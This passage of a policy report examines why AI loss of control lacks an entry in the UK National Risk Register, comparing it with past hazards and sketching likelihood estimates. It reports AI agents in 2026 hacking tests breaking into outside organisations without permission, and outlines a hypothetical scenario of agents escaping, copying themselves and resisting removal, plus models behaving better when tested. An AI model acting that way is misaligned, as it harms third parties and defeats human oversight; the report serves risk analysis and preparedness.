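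It is unclear whether officials have since written the emergency strategy or held the exercise. The law sets no deadline for writing the strategy, and the other deadlines depend on it. FEMA must hold the exercise within a year after the strategy is added to the federal plans, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year after the exercise.

FEMA's own future has also been in doubt, which makes the agency unlikely to give priority to a strategy with no due date. In 2025 President Trump set up a council to review FEMA. The homeland security secretary, who chaired it, generally supported Trump's calls to eliminate the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In September 2025 a House committee approved a different reform plan by 57 votes to 3. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the review council wanted to phase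 in its recommendations over two to three years.

The asteroid law of 2005 gave NASA a much clearer task, which was to find a stated share of objects above a stated size by a stated year. NASA staff could do most of the work with telescopes. The 2022 Act covers six very different hazards and asks two officials to coordinate many others. Under the Act, AI entered a government-commissioned assessment without any test of likelihood, which the British rules would not have allowed. But Willis and colleagues then recommended that governments develop plans for those risks whose assessments have "adequate evidence" behind them. This recommendation makes planning for a hazard depend on evidence, a requirement Congress had removed from the decision to assess one.

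The Act's timetable suits natural hazards better than new technologies. A ten-year gap between reports makes little difference for supervolcanoes, because the frequency of their eruptions hardly changes from one century to the next. The law does not require the next report on AI until December 2033.

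## Artificial intelligence in official risk assessments, 2021–2026

RAND found no compelling evidence that people could lose control of AI within 30 years. British ministers acknowledged the danger in 2021. By December 2026, the science department had included loss-of-control scenarios in its own register, and the Prime Minister had told Parliament that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The National Risk Register still had no separate entry for loss of control and gave no likelihood for it.

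### First mentions, 2021–2023

In September 2021 the government published its National AI Strategy, which was mainly about research and economic growth, but in which ministers also promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The term means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people but pursues goals its makers did not intend. This risk is close to what officials now call loss of control, but the promise gave emergency planners nothing specific to prepare for.

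AI first appeared in the public register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Officials listed it as a chronic risk. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* quotes much of the passage, in which officials praised AI's potential in fields such as drug development and noted "uncertainty about its transformative impact". They named misinformation and damage to the economy as harms, but did not name loss of control.

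They also wrote that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute" risks, so they did not regard it as purely slow-moving. But AI got neither a scenario nor a score because, as the Cabinet Office explained in the same edition, the government was still setting up a separate process for assessing chronic risks.

The Labour MP Darren Jones complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted the Prime Minister to set up a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the danger. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offered to help the government identify and assess chronic risks, "especially in AI and biosecurity".

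Ministers pointed to work outside the register. They were about to host the first global summit on AI safety and had promised, in a white paper earlier that year, to set up a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. The science department's later AI risk register seems to have come from that promise.

A government discussion paper published before the summit addressed the danger more directly. According to City AM's *No10*, officials wrote that they had "insufficient evidence to rule out" a future existential threat from misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled AI. Experts in the Government Office for Science thought this highly unlikely because AI systems would have to outpace countermeasures and avoid being switched off.

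That statement sounds alarming, but it would not be enough to show that a hazard meets the older guide's threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. A government can have too little evidence either to rule out a catastrophe or to list it.

The same research included several scenarios for 2030, which officials called plausible but did not adopt as policy. In one, AI-assisted cyber attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe. In another, AI disrupts employment and provokes a public backlash.

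### AI as a chronic risk in 2025

The UK government still classed AI as a chronic risk in its January 2025 register. It put the section on chronic risks in the methodology chapter, separate from the summaries of individual emergencies, so a local planner who read only those summaries would have missed that section.

Other parts of the government were already studying loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute, which the government had founded in 2023 to test advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. In the same speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were researching whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber attacks. He said they also wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control".

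The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July, contains very little about loss of control. Its four pages on AI concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It comes closest to loss of control when it lists "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges in its definition of the risk, but it does not explain what might happen if AI did outpace them.

They gave more detail on familiar harms, including biased decisions, fraud, convincing disinformation and job losses. They also noted that attackers could corrupt the data used to train AI. For the longer term, they were unsure how many jobs AI would displace and thought an arms race between countries might make international agreement on misuse harder.

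Officials also linked AI to seven other risks, five chronic and two acute. The acute ones were a cyber attack and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both, people carry out the attack with help from AI. None of the seven was an emergency in which the AI system itself was the problem.

This gap is surprising because officials wrote that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months, a figure they took from a 2023 review. At that rate, it would grow eightfold to sixteenfold in a year. Even if the true rate was much slower, the analysis will go out of date quickly, and the government may not replace it until the end of the Parliament.

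In October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, was more explicit than the emergency planners had been. He said in a speech that MI5 needed to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (The Independent, *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, 2025). He added that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. His speech is evidence that the security services took the risk of AI evading control seriously, but it does not show how likely that is.

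### Loss of control in a different register

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, the security minister, answered five days later. He pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and revealed that the science department kept an AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios and covered "the full spectrum of AI risks" to national security, defence, the economy and society.

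So someone in government had written down at least some ways control might be lost. But a departmental register is much less useful to emergency planners than the national assessment, where they can compare hazards. Jarvis did not give scores for the AI scenarios or describe what happens in them.

He also did not say whether the science department had proposed any of them for the national assessment, though it was the obvious department to do so. It may have proposed some without success, or it may not have proposed any.

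Mohamed's question was one of two on AI and national security that MPs tabled that day. Narayan, then a junior science minister, answered the other on 5 March. He said the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress" in AI, and that the AI Security Institute's work covered autonomous capabilities as well as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. He too gave no estimate of likelihood.

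### The register of July 2026

The next edition came out on 14 July 2026. In the guide to it, the UK government again described "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk. It said it was monitoring how AI affected the risks already in the register, and gave the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled attackers. Press accounts also emphasised cyber attacks. Defence Online (2026), for instance, reported that AI was making them more sophisticated and more common.

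AI loss of control is not among the new entries that officials announced. The announced changes account for all of the rise from 89 risks to 95, so an unannounced entry is unlikely. Officials could still have mentioned loss of control within another entry or assessed it in the classified version.

*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on the same day, describes "large, overlapping risks" from AI and other new technology to the economy, jobs and social trust. Its examples are deepfakes and cyber attacks on supply chains. It also lists eight emergencies or groups of emergencies from the past year, including storms, terrorist attacks and a hantavirus outbreak, none of which was an AI incident.

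| Date | British document or statement | How it treats AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | National AI Strategy | Source of growth, with some risks | "Non-aligned" AI as a long-term risk |
| August 2023 | National Risk Register | Chronic risk, not assessed | Not among the harms named |
| October 2023 | Paper for the AI safety summit | Scenarios for 2030 | Existential threat highly unlikely, but not ruled out |
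| January 2025 | National Risk Register | Chronic risk | No separate entry |
| July 2025 | *Chronic risks analysis* | Four-page entry | Only a reference to "outpacing safety measures" |
| February 2026 | Answer from Jarvis | Science department has its own AI risk register | Scenarios exist, with no details given |
| July 2026 | National Risk Register and guide | Chronic risk and an aid to cyber attack | No separate entry |

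### AI agents break into outside systems

Officials published the July register on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken in between 11 and 13 July. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, with software tools and little supervision. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

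The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and had no permission to attack Hugging Face. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that they gained access to its production database, which supports its live service. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

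OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had this problem too. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. ITPro reports that four Claude models were involved. Some of these incidents had therefore happened before the July register came out but were not yet public.

An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data in a breach connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Australian government said that no personal medical records were known to have been accessed and that there was no sign of wider damage.

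None of these incidents was loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, since the companies could still stop their agents and regaining control was not extremely costly. But they were much closer to it than the laboratory tests available when that report came out in February, because the agents entered real systems that belonged to other people. It is also worrying that OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, because a company that is able to switch an agent off may still not do so if it doesn't know what the agent is doing.

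The incidents provide less evidence about whether an AI system could keep running after people tried to stop it. The system would need capabilities such as copying itself to computers beyond the company's reach and surviving there. An official writing a worst-case scenario could start with the Hugging Face attack, but would have to base the rest on tests and expert judgement.

### Governments respond

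Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, answered questions about AI in the Commons in September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that he agreed it posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe. He had already given Narayan, by then the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table.

One question concerned a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But the problem extended beyond Anthropic, because the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

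After lobbying by Narayan, the institute had regained access by 12 October and was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The episode exposed a weakness in any British assessment of AI loss of control. British scientists can study a volcano in Iceland or measure the Sun without asking a company's permission, but a few American firms hold most of the evidence about the newest AI models.

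Narayan announced the government's main response to the incidents in a speech that day. He cited the Australian breach and said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's defences would fail in a similar way. He also told AI companies to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

The most concrete measures concerned ordinary cyber security. Two pilot schemes had already used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, and Narayan wanted to extend them. A central monitoring service had helped cut the average time to fix a weakness from 50 days to eight. Such measures make it harder for any intruder to break in, whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions.

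Narayan also asked the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy to develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) summarised this as preparing for "serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems". This work is the part of the package most like what a lead department does for a listed risk, though the officials had no published scenario to plan for.

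Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be amended to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. LBC and ITPro reported only that the government would explore changes, which seems more accurate. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found that the announcement contained no new regulatory powers, no timetable and no obligations on AI developers.

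The government also promised to look at how organisations could report "near miss incidents" and how others could learn from them, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. The Blackett panel had made a similar recommendation in 2012. Because AI loss of control has no record, near misses may be the best data officials can get.

How much they learn will depend on who has to report. Polo warned that the duty might apply only to the operators of hospitals, power stations and other essential services, not to AI companies. A hospital can report that somebody broke into its network, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. If an AI company catches an agent before it gets out of the laboratory, there will be no victim to report the incident.

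The autumn Budget then funded protection against AI risks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for an initiative to protect people from biological threats that AI might make worse. By the government's later account, the Budget also provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defences with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Britain was therefore spending substantial sums on AI risks without a national entry for loss of control, although much of the money was meant to counter misuse of AI.

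### The Prime Minister's evidence on 30 November

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which he had asked the institute to publish. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

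The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The institute thought this had come much closer in recent months because AI companies were increasingly using their models to develop the next ones. It also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" (quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times). It knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

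Some of its evidence came from tests of how long a cyber task AI could complete without help. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported the institute's finding that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, newer models had brought the doubling time below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

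The last two editions of the National Risk Register were 18 months apart. Over that period, the two doubling times would increase the length of the tasks by:

2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8 times

2^(18/5) ≈ 12 times

An assessment of AI's abilities made for one edition could therefore be badly wrong by the next. But the ability to complete longer cyber tasks does not by itself mean that people are losing control, because capability is only one of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

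The institute's letter is the strongest official British statement on loss of control so far, but it is difficult to translate into a score. The phrase "could advance faster" gives no probability, and the published quotations give no date by which this might happen. An assessor would still have to decide whether the worst plausible case could happen within the next five years.

At the same hearing, Burnham discussed a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that had forced some of its services offline. He said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a press notice from the following day, says only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. The attack was apparently a case of people using AI as a weapon, so it should not count as a precedent for loss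 of control.

It may still have influenced the politics. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

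Burnham also wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit Britain was to host in November 2027. The first of its four principles would be that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. The other three concerned openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

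Agreement may be hard to reach. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart of Britain's institute had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

In the UK, the government scheduled a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. It also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment would only commit ministers to reviewing whether the new cyber rules should cover government services. The press notice contained nothing about the National Risk Register.

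### Official lists in other countries

The European Union explicitly names loss of control, but it does so in rules for companies. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. The others are harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs the code agrees to analyse these risks, decide whether they are acceptable before it releases a model, and report serious incidents to the European authorities.

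The European code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack might meet the code's definition, at least while nobody was reliably directing the agents, but it clearly does not meet the report's. Before listing the hazard, officials would have to choose between these definitions, and their choice could greatly change the likelihood they assign to it.

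Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks whether or not they sign. This approach gives the work to the developers, who know the most about the models, but it does not give hospitals or emergency services a plan for what to do if a company fails.

In August 2025, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, noted in *Time* that China's new National Emergency Response Plan named AI safety alongside pandemics and cyber attacks. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the term could cover a faulty system, a malicious user or an AI that escapes control. An AI safety framework that Chinese standards officials published the following month explicitly mentions loss of control, but it is guidance for developers and users, not an emergency plan.

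The Canadian case is a looser comparison. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight body, included "Artificial intelligence runs wild" in a list of 35 possible disruptions. The entry was mainly about AI spreading faster than society could adapt, which is closer to the passive form of loss of control. The exercise was meant to help policymakers think ahead, so listing a hazard did not make any department responsible for it.

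### Who has pressed for an entry

Mohamed's question in February is the clearest request for a British entry on loss of control. Others have raised related concerns. Ginns wanted better assessment of chronic AI risks, and Polo criticised the lack of duties on companies. In September 2026 Jones, who had by then served as a Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

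Jones was responding to warnings from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of not acting responsibly in a race to build self-improving AI. His colleague Evan Hubinger then wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everybody within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe.

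Suppose that officials took Hubinger's 10% literally and assumed the same risk every year. The chance over the register's five-year period would be:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(5/10) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%

This would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same as a pandemic. But the likelihood score depends on when in the decade Hubinger expects the danger. If he expects most of it in the second half, when AI may be far more capable, the five-year figure falls below 5% and the likelihood score drops to 3 or lower. His estimate is also for human extinction, which is narrower than loss of control, so anyone who shares his view should think loss of control is more likely than extinction.

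The larger problem is that this is one researcher's judgement. Hubinger works on AI safety and knows the technology well, but people who choose that field tend to be more worried than others. Three years earlier, experts in the Government Office for Science had called an existential threat highly unlikely. The AI Security Institute's tests and the incidents of 2026 are better evidence because other people can examine them, though neither provides a percentage.

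The advocates have had more success in changing how government is organised than in changing the register. In 2023 Jones asked for a group of senior ministers to track AI risks, and in November 2026 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee much like the one Jones had asked for.

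## How the precedents apply to AI loss of control

By December 2026, AI loss of control had several of the things that helped earlier hazards onto official lists, including public advocates, alarming incidents and some scientific evidence. The table compares it with those hazards. The asteroid case is American and the others are British. Delays run from the trigger, or from the formal call for a listing, to publication.

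| Hazard | Why the record was thin | Trigger | Main advocates | Substitute for a record | Lead body | Form of entry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Three events in a century | SARS and H5N1 | Health officials and advisers | Past pandemics | Department of Health | Acute | None, in the first edition |
| Volcanic ash | No modern disruption in Britain | Eruption of April 2010 | Geologists, then MPs | Eruption history | Unclear in 2010 | Acute | 21 months |
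| Severe space weather | Old hazard, new technology | The same eruption | Space scientists | Magnetic records and engineering models | Met Office, later several departments | Acute | 21 months |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Steady harm, no single disaster | No event | Sally Davies | Laboratory trends and projections | Department of Health | Text in 2015, matrix in 2020, chronic analysis in 2025 | 24 months to the text |
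| Digital resilience failure | One smaller outage | CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 | Officials themselves | Extrapolation from the outage | Not named in the guide | Acute | 24 months |
| Asteroids | No major modern disaster | Comet collision with Jupiter, July 1994 | Astronomers | Moon craters and sky surveys | NASA | Survey goal, later a law | Four years to the goal |
| AI loss of control | No event of the kind | Possibly the incidents of July 2026 | Campaigners, MPs and AI researchers | Tests, incidents and expert judgement | Probably the science department | Brief chronic entry on AI in general | Open |

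Every listed hazard had a substitute for the missing record, though some substitutes were much better than others. Astronomers could count craters, whereas officials wrote the digital entry by imagining a larger version of one outage. That entry is probably the most encouraging precedent for people who want AI loss of control listed, because officials accepted a scenario well beyond anything that had happened. But the outage had stopped services around the world, and the AI incidents of July 2026 did much less damage.

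Those campaigning for AI to be recognized as a threat are in a weaker position than Davies was. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers back a campaign for formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads it through the campaign group ControlAI. Davies was a senior official who already had the support of two departments, whereas ControlAI has to persuade a department from outside. ControlAI is also asking for something broader than a register entry, and official recognition would not by itself give emergency planners a scenario.

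The science department is the most likely lead, since it already has loss-of-control scenarios in its own register. When an MP asked how the government coordinated preparedness for such scenarios, Narayan, then a junior minister in that department, replied.

### How long listing took

The British delays in the table range from 21 months for volcanic ash to 24 months for antimicrobial resistance and digital failure. At that point antimicrobial resistance got only a few paragraphs, and it was not added to the matrix for another five years and nine months. Much of the similarity between the delays comes from the publication calendar, so they are weaker evidence of the British system's normal speed than they appear.

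The UK Government has published the last three editions of its national risk register about 18 months apart. If a trigger falls at a random point in an 18-month cycle, the hazard cannot appear in a new edition for nine months on average, even if officials need no time to assess it.

The CrowdStrike outage came six months before the January 2025 edition and 24 months before the July 2026 one. It led to an entry only in the later edition, so preparing the entry probably took between six and 24 months. Volcanic ash was in the first edition after the eruption, so preparing that entry took at most 21 months. Any preparation time between six and 21 months would fit both cases.

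Counting 21 to 24 months from the AI incidents of July 2026 gives a date between April and July 2028. But if officials keep to the recent spacing between editions, the next two will come out in about January 2028 and July 2029, outside that period. If officials assessed AI loss of control in less than 18 months, they could include it in the first. If they took slightly longer, it would not be published until the second, three years after the incidents.

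The classified assessment could include AI loss of control much earlier than the published register. The Cabinet Office says it is "dynamically updating" its risk products, and officials assessed space weather in 2011, the year before they published its entry.

These dates show when an entry could appear if officials decided to add one, but not how likely they are to do so. All the British cases in the table reached the register in some form, so they don't show what share of proposals officials accept. The table also leaves out hazards that are still waiting, because their delay can't yet be measured, and this makes the process look faster than it is.

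The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice. For space weather, counting from the American report of 2008 instead of the ash cloud lengthens the delay from 21 months to more than three years. For AI, the count could start from the National AI Strategy of September 2021, in which case the delay would already be more than five years.

### Hazards without an entry of their own

A proper test would compare the proposals officials accepted with those they turned down, but the government does not publish its list of "risks under review". The best-documented hazard that did not get its own assessment is a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. This burst of energy, released when a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, can damage electronics over a very large area.

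The Defence Committee's *Developing Threats* (2012) examined the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion together with space weather. The evidence that such a pulse can cause damage is more direct than any evidence for AI loss of control. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse knocked out streetlights, set off fire alarms and damaged telephone equipment in Hawaii, some 900 miles away.

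The government still did not assess the pulse separately, but as part of the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by another state or its proxy. It considered such an attack unlikely but serious enough for the second tier of national security priorities. Hammond (2012) explained the reasoning in *3rd annual Electrical Infrastructure Security Summit*, a speech he gave as defence secretary. Only a few states had the necessary warheads and missiles, the government thought none of them intended such an attack, and terrorists had easier options. He therefore thought extra money might do more good against cyber attacks. He also said there was a "significant possibility" that space weather would disrupt Britain's electrical infrastructure within five years.

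The two hazards could do similar damage to a power grid. One got its own entry because officials thought it much more likely and because no existing entry covered it. The Defence Committee urged the government to protect infrastructure and keep its assessment under review, which is not quite asking for an entry, so this is an imperfect example of the government refusing one.

Including a hazard in a broader entry can leave gaps in planning. For example, the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion begins with an extremely fast phase that can destroy microelectronics and ends with a slower one that resembles a geomagnetic storm. Protecting transformers against geomagnetic storms should help with the slow phase but would do little against the fast one. Similarly, a plan for a large IT outage would be useful in a loss-of-control emergency but might not prepare responders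 for software that resists removal.

Officials left asteroids off the register because a direct hit on Britain is probably too rare to meet the threshold. The BBC's *Coronavirus is here. What else should we be worried about?* noted that the 2020 register did not mention asteroid strikes, although Tony Blair's government had briefly taken them seriously in 2000. Scientists cannot show that AI loss of control is similarly rare, so a lack of evidence is more likely than rarity to keep it off the register.

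A hazard that has never happened can still enter a risk register. The 2026 register includes "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", which scores 3 for likelihood (1–5%) and 4 for impact on the matrix in the UK government guide. No countries have fought a nuclear war by mistake, so officials cannot have estimated this likelihood by counting past events. But countries have come close several times, and the weapons and their effects are well understood.

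### A loss-of-control scenario in the space-weather format

The scenarios that space scientists wrote for the Cabinet Office are a useful model because they require an author to say what does the damage, how severe it could be and how good the evidence is. Hapgood and colleagues describe each one as a revisable interpretation of existing research, so the format can be used before the science is settled.

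Suppose AI agents escape a company's test environment and copy themselves to computers elsewhere. The company shuts down the originals, but the copies keep running and disrupt online services while they look for more computing power. Removing them all takes several weeks. This is an illustration, not an official scenario. The table shows how much of this scenario the evidence from 2026 could support.

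| Field | Draft entry | Can evidence from 2026 fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Online services and the organisations that depend on them | Yes. Agents entered the live systems of outside organisations |
| What does the damage | Agents running on computers their developer cannot switch off | Partly. Agents broke into other systems, but their developers could still stop them |
| Reasonable worst case | Copies spread faster than people can remove them | No. Laboratory tests cover only parts of this |
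| Extent | Several computing providers in different countries | Partly. The incidents involved several organisations |
| Duration | Several weeks | No. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days |
| Source | Incident reports, capability tests and a structured survey of experts | Yes for the first two |
| Quality of evidence | Good for break-ins, poor for survival after shutdown | Yes. An assessor could write this now |

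The evidence on extent is slightly stronger than the Hugging Face attack alone suggests. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that another company, Modal, knew that the same rogue agent had tried to compromise users of Modal's platforms.

Severity is the hardest field to fill. For the power grid, scientists could use the speed at which the magnetic field changes. A comparable measure for AI would be the average number of new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. As with the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic, the number of copies grows if this average is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

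Suppose each copy makes another every 20 days. If defenders take 50 days on average to remove a copy, the result is:

50 / 20 = 2.5 new copies for each one

If they take eight days, it is:

8 / 20 = 0.4 new copies for each one

The British government took an average of 50 days to fix a weakness in its systems before it introduced central monitoring, and eight days afterwards. Removing an AI agent is a different task and could be much harder, especially if the agent hides. But planners can work to shorten removal times, so measuring them would be more useful than a general warning about rogue AI.

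Researchers can test some of the components. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that results on self-replication and similar abilities depend on the model, its software tools, the environment, the task and the budget. An assessor would need to record all of these, because a model that can copy itself in a weakly protected laboratory may fail on a commercial network. The paper also cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. This is relevant to how long a loss of control might last, because an agent with money could rent servers instead of having to steal access to them.

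The scenario also needs a likelihood. For hazards that have not yet occurred, the Singapore document recommends structured methods of the kind used in nuclear safety and aircraft control. One such method is to break the accident into steps. Suppose that the accident needs four steps within five years, which are capability, propensity, opportunity and a failure to regain control quickly. If each step has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the likelihood is:

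0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

At 30% for each step, it is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

An expert could reasonably hesitate between 10% and 30% for each of the four steps, but using 30% throughout gives a probability 81 times higher than using 10%. The lower estimate would score 1 for likelihood and the higher would score 2. Both still exceed 1 in 20,000 over five years, the threshold in the 2015 and 2020 registers. An estimate would fall below that threshold only if the steps averaged about 8% or less.

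The numerical threshold is therefore low for a hazard that many experts consider possible, and it is harder to provide evidence for the number. The method can also mislead, because adding steps tends to make any disaster look less likely, and an assessor who considers only one route to the disaster will leave out the others.

Planners could use a completed scenario to decide where to concentrate. In this example the removal time matters a great deal, so they would need a way to quickly identify whose agents were involved. The measures in the Singapore document include ways to identify AI agents so that investigators can trace the agents' actions. Its contributors also made "societal resilience" a separate research area in 2026 because preventive measures had not stopped a growing number of incidents.

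### Where AI differs from the precedents

The likelihood of AI loss of control, unlike that of a volcanic eruption, could change with every new model. The Singapore Consensus puts models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company could therefore develop a dangerous capability just after one register came out, and the public could download a model with a similar capability before the next register.

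Officials could agree in advance which findings would trigger a new assessment, such as a model passing a realistic test of self-replication. Astronomers similarly set the odds that would trigger a public alert before they found the asteroid 2024 YR4. Emergency plans cannot change as quickly as a risk score, so they would have to be based on consequences that are likely to stay the same from one model to the next.

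Expert estimates are a bigger difficulty. Peers thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade, according to a report quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Anthropic researcher Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

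These views may be closer than they sound. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means about 80–90%, which would leave a 10–20% chance of the opposite. The peers may not have meant the phrase so precisely, which is why an official should ask experts for numbers.

There is still disagreement about AI loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing fast. The House of Lords Library calls the pathways to loss of control theoretical and says their likelihood and impact are both uncertain. Lloyd, a government minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that its possible development must be taken seriously.

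Some of this disagreement should disappear if experts assess the same scenario over the same period. For example, human extinction within ten years is a different event from agents that escape for several weeks. Officials can show the remaining disagreement as a wide range on the matrix, as they did for digital resilience failure.

They also listed space weather while experts were arguing about its severity. Avi Schnurr, who chaired a council on electrical infrastructure security, told the Defence Committee of an American estimate that the effects of a great storm could last five to ten years, and he did not expect Britain to fare better. Chris Train of National Grid thought Britain would suffer much less because its network is more interconnected, though his company estimated a 91% probability that an extreme storm would disconnect some part of Great Britain's grid. But everyone in that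 argument agreed that severe storms happen. Some AI experts doubt that loss of control is possible at all, and showing a wide range on the matrix would not resolve that disagreement.

AI companies also hold much of the evidence. Space weather had a milder version of this problem. *Roundtable Discussion* (Steinmann and Riley-Smith, 2024) reports that manufacturers of aviation and satellite equipment were unwilling to share information about its weaknesses. Experts at the roundtable suggested a secure platform for sensitive data and a legal minimum for what companies share. Officials could use both measures with AI developers.

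AI developers also hold the evidence about the hazard itself, so outsiders would need to test the models. The Singapore Consensus discusses testing arrangements in which outside evaluators cannot see a model's inner workings and the developer cannot see which tests they run. This would protect both sides' secrets, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use. Reports from victims are a useful check. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

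Officials would then have to decide whether loss of control is a malicious risk or an accident. The Singapore document includes both accidental and intentional scenarios. The choice affects the score because malicious risks are assessed over two years instead of five, and a two-year period would miss most of the danger from a technology that is improving quickly. For example, if the yearly likelihood starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the chance is about 0.3% over two years, which scores 2, but about 3.1% over five years, which scores 3.

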